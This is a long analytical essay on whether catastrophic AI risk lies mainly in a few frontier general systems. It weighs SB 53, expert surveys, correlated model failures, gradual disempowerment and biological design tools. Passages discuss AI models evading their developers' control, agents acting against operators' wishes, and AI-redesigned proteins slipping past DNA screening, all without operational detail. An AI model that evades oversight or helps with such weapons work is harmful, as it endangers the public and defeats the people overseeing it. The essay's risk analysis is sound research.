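# The argument that catastrophic AI risk concentrates in a few frontier general systems

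## The argument and its terms

Most artificial intelligence (AI) models in everyday use are narrow, built for a single job such as scoring card payments for fraud, looking for tumors in scans, or picking out faulty parts in a factory. A handful of companies also build general systems, which can do many different jobs, such as drafting a contract or debugging software. The concentration argument is that the risk of an AI catastrophe lies almost entirely in those few general systems, however many narrow models there are.

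The US Food and Drug Administration's list of medical devices that use AI has 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). As of September 2026, none of them used generative AI or a large language model, the type of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By contrast, Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced models, covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The ratio between the two figures means little because one counts devices and the other counts companies.

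### Narrow, general, agentic and frontier

A narrow model does one task or works in one domain. Its output can surprise people, but only within that task or domain. A chess engine may find a move that no grandmaster would consider, but it will only play chess. A narrow model can still be powerful. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists chess, Go and shogi among the tasks at which AI has clearly surpassed people. It also lists protein structure prediction, where DeepMind's own AlphaFold is more accurate than the most capable scientists.

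A general system can do a wide range of cognitive tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically built for. Generality comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use a scale from 0 to 5, where 1 is mastery of a single task, such as one game, and 5 is the ability to do every cognitive task humans do. The distinction between general and narrow systems already matters in practice because most existing standards for managing AI risk predate general systems and address narrow ones, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

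The field has no standard definition of an agentic system, so this report uses the term for a system that pursues goals over many steps by taking actions with little human direction. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. The older textbook definition, anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, would include a thermostat. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) therefore treats "agentic" as a spectrum. A system is more agentic the less supervision it needs and the more complex the goals and surroundings it can handle. Plain ChatGPT is low on that spectrum. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) doesn't count it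 as agentic at all, but would count a system that took a research question and then found, filtered and summarized the papers on its own.

A frontier system is a general system at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, whether or not its developer has released it. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, uses a similar definition and excludes AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo as powerful but narrow. The capability needed to meet such a definition rises as the technology improves. California's SB 53 instead sets a fixed threshold, covering models that are general by design and took more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is easier to check, but it measures the size of a training run and only indirectly what the model can do. It also becomes outdated,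 and the law requires a state agency to advise every year on whether to update it.

These properties vary separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems on four scales, each from 0 to 5. "Efficacy" is their term for how much a system can change its surroundings, weighted by how consequential those surroundings are.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
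| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

All four systems are old by the standards of late 2026, but the pattern does not depend on their age. The Waymo car has the most autonomy of the four but less generality than the chatbot. AlphaGo gets the same autonomy score as Claude with tools because it picks every move without help, yet it can affect nothing beyond the board. None of the scales measures raw skill, so AlphaGo's superhuman play does not show up in its row. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also count generality as one ingredient of agency, but the concentration argument depends on separating the two.

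A system's place on these scales can also change. Developers can turn a chat model into an agent by adding a "scaffold", a program that prompts the model to plan toward a goal and carry out the plan step by step, with tools such as a web browser. According to the UK government paper, additions like this need little computing power, and many people with access to a trained model could make them cheaply. The description "general but barely agentic" may therefore apply to a product more than to the model inside it.

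### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In the *Executive summary* of Keep The Future Human (2025), Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre says humans are so effective because they have all three, and that a machine with all three at or above the level of top human experts could replace people wholesale and would be very hard to control.

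In a later chapter of Keep The Future Human, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre grades the risk of systems by how many of the three properties they have. Aguirre treats systems with only one as the least problematic, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo (capable, but narrow and easy to control). Systems with two are more useful and more dangerous, and will take serious effort to manage. Aguirre thinks that nobody should build systems with all three at a high level, at least for now. Even systems in the low-risk group are not safe in every use, and Aguirre compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

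In 2025 Aguirre placed existing AI systems outside the overlap of capability, generality and autonomy. Some were capable but narrow, some were general but needed constant oversight, and some were autonomous only within a limited scope. That classification is harder to maintain now that OpenAI and Anthropic describe agents that run on general models and carry out tasks independently.

Aguirre's worst case requires all three properties together because it involves AI systems escaping human control. The concentration argument also covers cases where a person supplies the goal and directs the work, for instance toward a biological weapon. A general and highly capable system could contribute to that kind of catastrophe even with little autonomy.

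### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of very many deaths, or a lasting loss of human control over society. Laws and surveys use more exact thresholds, which differ greatly from one another.

The lowest threshold for catastrophic risk is in SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The figure of 50 is a policy choice, and an earlier draft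 used 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Because the definition covers only frontier models, a narrow model cannot pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many deaths it contributes to. The definition therefore assumes part of the concentration argument and is not evidence for it.

Surveys use a higher threshold for catastrophic harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in several rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less tangible damage to civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by late 2030. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these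 harms are not equally severe, and a loss of $100 billion is far easier to imagine than a million deaths. Environmental harm and inequality were among the five risks that stayed above 10% even in a scenario with practical countermeasures, and neither has to come from a single dangerous system.

The estimated probability of an AI catastrophe depends on how much harm counts as one. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts for two thresholds, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected from the same panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, the median was 1% by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid.

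A low threshold for catastrophe also means that more kinds of AI could cause one. For the smaller event, forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A narrow model that controls part of a power grid could plausibly make such an error, but it is much harder to see how it could kill a tenth of humanity. Anyone who says that narrow models pose no catastrophic risk therefore has to specify how large a catastrophe they mean.

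### The five premises

With the terms in place, the concentration argument runs as follows.

1. The most dangerous AI systems in existence set the level of catastrophic risk. The number of systems does not.
2. Narrow models add almost nothing to that risk.
3. One sufficiently capable general or agentic system could be enough to cause a catastrophe.
4. Its developer need not release it. Internal deployment, meaning use inside the company that built it, could be enough.
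5. Few systems will have that level of capability at the time when it matters.

**Conclusion:** catastrophic AI risk lies almost entirely in a few frontier general systems, whatever the number of narrow models.

The conclusion is about where catastrophic AI risk lies, not how large it is. People can accept it whether they think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely or expect one within the decade.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. The argument needs premise 2 because premise 1 alone does not rule out catastrophic risk from narrow models. The most dangerous system in the world might be a narrow one, such as a model for designing pathogens. The "or" in premise 3 allows for a general system that does little on its own but that a person could direct toward mass harm. Systems that are agentic but narrow, such as self-driving cars, fall under premise 2 instead. Premise 4 concerns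 where to look for the risk, since a regulator who examined only products on the market could miss the dangerous system. The word "few" in the conclusion depends on premise 5. If thousands of organizations could each run a sufficiently capable system, the risk would still lie in general systems, but watching a handful of companies would no longer be enough to monitor it.

Several people and institutions hold some version of the argument, though usually only part of it. Aguirre comes close to premises 2 and 3, and wants governments to stop anyone from building the most dangerous combination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, also supports premise 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept a weaker form of premise 2, that highly specialized agents can cause serious trouble within their own domain but are unlikely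 to cause it across many sectors at once. In the 2023 discussion paper, UK officials supported premise 5 as a description of their own time, when a few well-resourced organizations built the best models.

California's legislators accepted premise 4, at least as a precaution. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The legislators were less sure that premise 5 would remain true. They warned in the law's opening findings (AGORA's text) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

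The two most developed objections are to premises 3 and 4. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, doubts the assumption behind premise 3 because he thinks general ability could arrive as many bounded services without a unified agent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject premise 4's emphasis on unreleased systems because they think AI does harm mainly through deployment, which institutions slow down.

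## Whether the number of AI systems matters

According to premise 1, the most dangerous AI systems in existence set the level of catastrophic risk, and the number of systems does not. Someone who calls the number irrelevant could mean any of three things:

- Narrow models do not cause catastrophes.
- The fact that narrow models are still so common is no evidence that the risk is low.
- People who oversee AI for catastrophic risk can ignore narrow models.

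The claim about evidence is the easiest to defend. The fact that most AI models still do routine jobs like sorting parcels is weak evidence that worries about an AI catastrophe are overblown. It would be good evidence only if narrow models would be much rarer in a world that also had a dangerous general system, and there is little reason to expect that. A bank with a cheap, well-tested fraud model has no reason to scrap it because a company elsewhere has trained something far more capable.

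The fact that most AI models are narrow is only weak evidence against the existence of a dangerous general system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person gives a 10% chance that such a system exists, and thinks narrow models would be in the majority with 95% probability if it does and 99% probability if it does not. Learning that narrow models are in the majority should lower the person's estimate from 10% to about 9.6%. Slow adoption of general systems might be better evidence, as holders of the diffusion view argue, but that is a different fact from the number of narrow models.

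### Adding up small probabilities

The claim about causes depends partly on arithmetic. Let p1 be the probability that system 1 causes a catastrophe in a given year, p2 the probability for system 2, and so on up to system n. Assume that the systems are independent, meaning that a catastrophe from one makes a catastrophe from another neither more nor less likely. The chance that no system causes a catastrophe is then (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn), and the chance that at least one does is

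P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)

The table applies the formula to three groups of systems. All the inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Group | Number of systems | Yearly probability for each | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow models, extremely safe | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% |
| Narrow models, slightly less safe | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% |
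| Frontier systems | 5 | 1 in 100 | 4.9% |

If a million narrow models each have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, almost all the risk comes from the five frontier systems. If that chance is one in ten million, the narrow models together pose about twice the risk of the frontier systems, even though each frontier system is 100,000 times as dangerous as each narrow model. The two groups pose equal risk when that chance is about one in 20 million.

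The number of systems therefore matters unless the probability for a narrow model is exactly zero. Premise 1 is too strong as it stands, but a weaker version is still true: we can't estimate the risk from the count without also estimating how dangerous each system is. The concentration argument then depends on premise 2, which has to mean that the probability for each narrow model is so small that it stays small even when multiplied by a very large number.

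It is hard to show from experience alone that narrow models pose very little risk. Suppose a million narrow models run for ten years without a catastrophe. If each has a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of causing one, a clean decade is 99% likely. If each has a one-in-ten-million chance, a clean decade is still about 37% likely. Ten safe years would therefore favor the lower figure by less than three to one, even though the higher figure is a hundred times as large. Defending premise 2 therefore requires reasons why a narrow model could not cause a catastrophe, as well as a good safety record.

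The narrow models will not all be equally safe either, and their average danger matters less than whether a few of them are dangerous. If nearly all of a million models pose no catastrophic risk, but ten each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, those ten together add about 1%, as much as one of the frontier systems in the table.

### Shared causes

Real AI systems are not independent. If the five frontier systems in the table had exactly the same flaws, so that either all of them or none caused a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1%, not 4.9%. If half of each system's risk came from a shared cause and half from causes of its own, the chance would be about 3%.

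With perfect correlation, the formula reduces to the largest single probability on the list. The most dangerous system then sets the level of risk and further systems add nothing, which is almost exactly what premise 1 states. The million narrow models would together carry the risk of a single model, at most one in ten million. The more AI systems share their causes of failure, the closer premise 1 comes to being true.

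There is good evidence that leading language models share many of their mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers. The correlations between pairs of models were between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all the models, so forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. But other work also supports the claim. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and warns that counting providers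 may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

Several causes are plausible. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that developers train their models on much of the same internet text, build them on the same basic architecture and refine them with similar methods. The overlap may also grow as models improve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weak models from the same company were.

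All of this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes, such as a bad forecast. Nobody knows whether failures severe enough to cause a catastrophe would correlate as strongly. For example, a terrorist might misuse one company's model without anyone misusing another company's model in the same way.

Correlation makes it less likely that at least one system fails, but much more likely that all of them fail together. If five systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all five fail that year is one in ten billion if their failures are independent and 1% if they are perfectly correlated. This matters if people rely on one AI system to catch another's errors, because a monitor with the same blind spots will miss the same problems. It also matters if a catastrophe requires many systems to fail at once.

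The stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 is a small precedent for harm caused by many narrow programs behaving alike. Trading algorithms far simpler than today's language models followed similar rules and reacted to one another, briefly wiping out nearly $1 trillion in market value.

### Catastrophes without a single culprit

A deeper objection to premise 1 is that the formula only covers catastrophes that a single system causes on its own. If a catastrophe needs many systems acting together, each system's probability of causing it alone can be zero, and the formula, which combines those probabilities, will give zero however large the real risk is.

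In a hypothetical country, 1,000 narrow models each control 0.1% of the power supply, and the grid collapses if it loses 20% at once. No model can bring down the grid alone. If each model has an independent 1% chance of failing on any given day, about ten fail on a typical day and the grid keeps running. If all 1,000 share a flaw that has a 1% daily chance of appearing, the grid collapses three or four times a year. Testing the models one at a time would give the same results in both cases.

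In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops this kind of objection for existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI system. An accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the second pattern to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a large total.

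Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use networks of household devices to attack infrastructure, and governments constantly watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would end civilization by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and the blackouts set off a financial crash. Governments cannot coordinate a response because people no longer trust them or one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

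The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread and economic effects of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can quickly become global, but weaker evidence that such a crisis could become permanent, since most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh also accepts that the feedback between disruptions is hard to model, and calls for simulations to test the idea.

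The cyberattack in the scenario could well come from a single powerful system, but the number of other AI systems still matters because they have made society more fragile. The probabilities in the formula are therefore not fixed. If heavy dependence on AI raised the risk from each of the five frontier systems from 1% to 2%, the total risk would rise from 4.9% to 9.6% without any change in the frontier systems.

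### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which wide adoption of AI does harm without a collapse or a trigger. The paper starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less visibly, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.

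About 60% of US output goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of demand. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money by working. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose ground to those that don't. Wages then shrink as a share of the economy, and businesses have less reason to produce what ordinary people need.

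States face similar pressures. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. Governments also depend on soldiers and police officers who can refuse an order, and automated forces would remove that check. In culture, harmful ideologies have so far needed human followers and have tended to die out when they destroyed the communities that held them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves.

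Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy part of society to correct the others can backfire. If the state makes up for lost wages by distributing the wealth that AI produces, citizens come to rely on a state that is ceasing to depend on them. If nothing stops this process, Kulveit and colleagues expect humans to end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and possibly unable to meet their basic needs.

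*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could remain numerous and prosperous while being disempowered. Their disempowerment would be permanent only if they lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. That would be a catastrophe in the sense of a lasting loss of human control over society, even if nobody died.

All of this could happen while each AI system does exactly what its operator asked, without seeking power or malfunctioning, so a search for the most dangerous system would find nothing unusual. The formula suits weapons much better than gradual disempowerment. Chin (2025) draws the same contrast in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classing the misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as a risk from a single agent with a direct path to harm, and gradual loss of control as a risk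 involving many agents and feedback between them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or influence tend to organize, as the Luddites did when they smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers did when they went on strike over AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

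These are good reasons to doubt that humanity would drift into powerlessness without a fight, but they give us less reason to think humanity would win. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to make protest and revolt much harder, and Jedlička thinks the conflict over AI could itself be among the most serious disruptions. A catastrophe of that kind would not have a single AI system as its cause either.

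### Many copies of a few general models

Defenders of the concentration argument can reply that these scenarios mostly involve the adoption of general systems. Kulveit and colleagues themselves argue that AI could differ from earlier technologies, which automated narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people more complex work to move on to. AI may compete with humans across nearly all cognitive work, leaving little to move on to. Even a million more narrow systems, such as fraud filters and tumor detectors, would not have that effect.

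Early evidence about disempowerment also comes from general systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a large number of real conversations with AI assistants. Some users treated the assistant as an authority over them, and some appeared to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. The paper studied individuals, so it cannot show that whole societies are losing influence. But a single general product can reach a very large population, since ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025.

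Figures like that make it unclear what "the number of systems" should count. Hundreds of millions of people may be talking to copies of one model. Those copies could be counted as a vast number of systems or as a single trained model, and they share nearly all their flaws. Gradual disempowerment could therefore involve many copies but only a few trained models. This reply works well against the objection that the harm would come from narrow models, but it is a weaker defense of premise 3, which concerns what one system could do.

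The reply leaves two gaps. First, a model does not have to be at the frontier to replace an office worker. Once general models can do most office work, cheaper models a year or two behind the best could do much of the replacing, and there may be many of them. Gradual disempowerment therefore supports the concentration argument's conclusion that the risk lies in general systems, but not that it lies in frontier ones.

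The second gap is that Kasirzadeh's scenario depends less on general systems than the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It includes trading algorithms, surveillance tools and recommender systems (programs that choose what people see online), many of which are narrow. It also gives advanced assistants and agents a large part, and the final cyberattack would probably need a capable one. But if narrow systems did much of the earlier damage, premise 2 would be wrong for this kind of catastrophe, even though no narrow system could have caused it alone.

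### The survey of 272 experts

The survey by Saeri and colleagues, the most detailed recent evidence on expert opinion, found that experts think catastrophic risk comes from many sources, at least when the sources are types of risk. If they had thought it came from only one or two, that would have been some support for concentration.

The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers between rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. Each expert estimated severity only for the types of risk they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts assessed each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, the highest being the catastrophic level described earlier.

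The finding that 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10% assumes that companies and governments continue as they are. On the same assumption, these were the average estimates for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power and unequal benefits | 18.0% |
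| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures with the formula for independent risks, because they did not ask about the joint probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI-assisted biological attack, for instance, fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. If the other catastrophes happened only alongside the most likely one, the chance would be 21.5%.

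The individual figures may be too high as well. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do.

Saeri and colleagues sorted risks by the kind of harm rather than the kind of system, which is the main limitation of their survey as evidence about concentration. A narrow model for designing pathogens and a general chatbot that helps a terrorist would both come under weapons. Because they did not ask which systems the risks would come from, all eighteen types of risk could come from the same five frontier systems or from thousands of different models.

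The closest the survey came to this issue was a question about who is responsible for dealing with each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI, whom the survey listed separately from developers of specialized AI, received median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly every risk. They ranked highest, along with governments and other governance bodies. Saeri and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the concentration argument well, which is that safeguards on one general model can reduce many risks at once because the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development.

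But the ratings combined how much of the harm an actor causes, how able it is to prevent that harm, and how much it ought to do about it. A high score may mean only that general-purpose developers are in the best position to help. The experts' comments also suggest that some of the risk has no single source. They attributed much of the danger from concentrated power and inequality to economic and political structures, which safeguards on individual models cannot fix.

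### What oversight has to cover

The claim that oversight can ignore narrow models is the hardest of the three to defend. Narrow models can cause ordinary harm, such as when a scanning model misses a patient's tumor, so regulators have reason to check them. Even if regulators were concerned only with catastrophic risk, they could safely ignore narrow models only if both the total risk from individual models and the risk from many models acting together were negligible.

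For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, with international monitoring similar to the system for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. Only the oversight for decisive risks could concentrate on a few companies.

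Some of the necessary measurements have little to do with any individual system. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for audits of how similarly the models in a population behave, because a model can pass every test on its own and still add to a shared weakness. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems. Both measures depend on how widely organizations use AI, which a list of the most capable systems would not show.

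## Whether a narrow model could cause a catastrophe

Premise 2 is that narrow models add almost nothing to catastrophic risk. This is easy to accept for a model that sorts parcels, but much harder to accept for one that is better than any human at a single dangerous task, such as designing toxins.

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that progress has been uneven, with models superhuman at some tasks and far behind people at others. It argues that if this continues, the first society-wide harms should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. Its main example is a malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon and needs only a model with strong biological capabilities. It also mentions large cyberattacks and models helping amateurs build a "dirty bomb", an explosive that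 scatters radioactive material.

The article criticizes the fixation on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything humans can. But a system can fall far short of AGI without being narrow. A chatbot that is brilliant at virology and poor at most other things is still a general system, because it can attempt many tasks that nobody built it for. A model that coached an amateur through building a dirty bomb would probably be general too, since it would have to handle whatever questions came up. The case of an expert using a specialized biological model is a better test of premise 2.

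### Components and sufficient causes

Transformer compares a model that is dangerous but not very intelligent to a gun in the hands of a toddler. The comparison also works against the article, because a gun does nothing until someone picks it up. The gun is one of several causes that must combine to produce the harm, and it is not sufficient by itself.

No AI system is a sufficient cause of anything, since even the most capable agent needs electricity and computers, but the important difference between systems is how much else they can supply. A narrow design tool supplies only a design, so someone else has to intend harm, make a plan, revise it when something fails, and do the physical work. A general agent might do much of the planning itself and persuade or pay people to do the physical work. If it were acting against its operators' wishes, it would also supply the intent.

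A component can still add a lot of risk, depending on what the attacker already has. The table gives an example in which people who have decided to attempt a biological attack must succeed at three steps. The last column is the product of the three chances of success. All the inputs are invented.

| Attacker | Design | Planning | Physical work | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 1% | 5% | 2% | 1 in 100,000 |
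| Novice with a design tool | 5% | 5% | 2% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Novice with a design tool and a general agent | 50% | 50% | 4% | 1 in 100 |
| Expert team alone | 5% | 80% | 50% | 1 in 50 |
| Expert team with a design tool | 50% | 80% | 50% | 1 in 5 |

The design tool does little for the novice, who cannot use it well and would probably fail at the other steps. A general agent makes the novice 200 times as likely to succeed. But the design tool raises the expert team's chance of success from 2% to 20% without general AI. Which effect matters more depends partly on how many novices and expert teams would try, and there are far more novices. It also depends on whether the attacker needs a new design, since the tool adds much less for someone who copies a known pathogen.

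### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models that predict how biological molecules will behave or generate new ones. They are trained on data such as protein structures and genomes, and they count as narrow because they work in one domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, classes some of the broadest ones as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many tasks within biology. Defenders of premise 2 could use that classification to stop counting the most dangerous biological models as narrow, but they would be changing the premise's meaning to save it.

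Most biological tools are no cause for concern, but some are. The Global Risk Index, a project of the research organization RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, rated 13 of 57 leading tools "red" (high concern) and another 15 "amber" (needing case-by-case follow-up), according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Some of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that 61.5% of the tools with high misuse potential were fully open source, which works out to eight of the 13. It also cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

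A red rating describes how useful and accessible a tool would be to someone who wanted to misuse it. It does not give the probability of a catastrophe, and other assessments suggest that the tools of 2025 fell well short of one. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), written to advise the US government, considered three kinds of misuse:

- **Designing toxins:** Existing tools could do this, but the harm would probably be local, since toxins do not spread from person to person.
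- **Making an existing pathogen more dangerous:** Tools could model some relevant features, but the data were too poor and the biology too complex for them to do it well.
- **Designing a new virus from scratch:** No available tool could do this, and the National Academies knew of no dataset that could train one.

The finding about viruses soon needed qualification. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which a biological model generated a significantly modified virus from scratch. The virus infects bacteria, not people, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could design one that would spread through a human population. Designing such a virus would require predicting how it causes disease and passes between hosts, and the National Academies had found that current models could not do this accurately.

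More recent assessments describe steady progress without a breakthrough of that kind. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found that biological models still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, including the effects of viral mutations. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported that Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on AI-enabled bioweapons, said in August 2026 that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. Guerra was more concerned about open-source tools and data than about drug companies' proprietary ones.

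A design also has to be made into a physical organism or molecule before it can hurt anyone. AI-generated designs often fail, so someone has to make and test them. Many of those who tried would need to order synthetic DNA, and suppliers can screen the orders for dangerous sequences. This screening does not depend on the AI developer, but it has weakened. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes research from late 2025 in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs missed them. Upgraded programs now catch some of these sequences.

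Narrow systems may eventually do some of the physical work too. The experts NTI interviewed thought that the biggest change in the next two to five years could be models linked to automated laboratories, which would continuously design molecules, test them and retrain on the results. Even though such a system would still work only in biology and need someone to choose its goal, it could remove the need for much of the laboratory skill that now limits who can turn a design into something real.

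### Whether general models make the tools usable by novices

Most biological tools are hard to use without training. Users have to choose the right tool, prepare the data, write code and interpret the output. A general agent could do some of this for them.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested agents built on seven leading language models. They first asked the agents 61 questions, each in two formats, about which tool suited a job. Many of the models scored around 80% when a question described only a function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents then tried to operate two tools, one that predicts which viral mutations could escape immunity and one that designs proteins. They could run both, but most did so inconsistently, often because they mishandled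 data. Giving the agents more biological detail did not reliably help.

The tests covered only the first steps of using a tool. Lee and colleagues did no laboratory work and did not check whether the designed proteins would function. Models with closed weights, whose trained parameters only the developer holds, also refused many of the riskier requests. The scores therefore partly measure safeguards, and a model without them might score higher.

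Trials with human participants also suggest that AI helps much more with computer work than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Two earlier tests, one with GPT-4 and one by RAND, had found little or no significant benefit for planning an attack. NTI cites a randomized laboratory trial that found no statistically significant benefit for novices from mid-2025 models, although a smaller study pointed toward some benefit. These models are now well behind the frontier, so the trials are better evidence of which tasks remain difficult than of how difficult they are.

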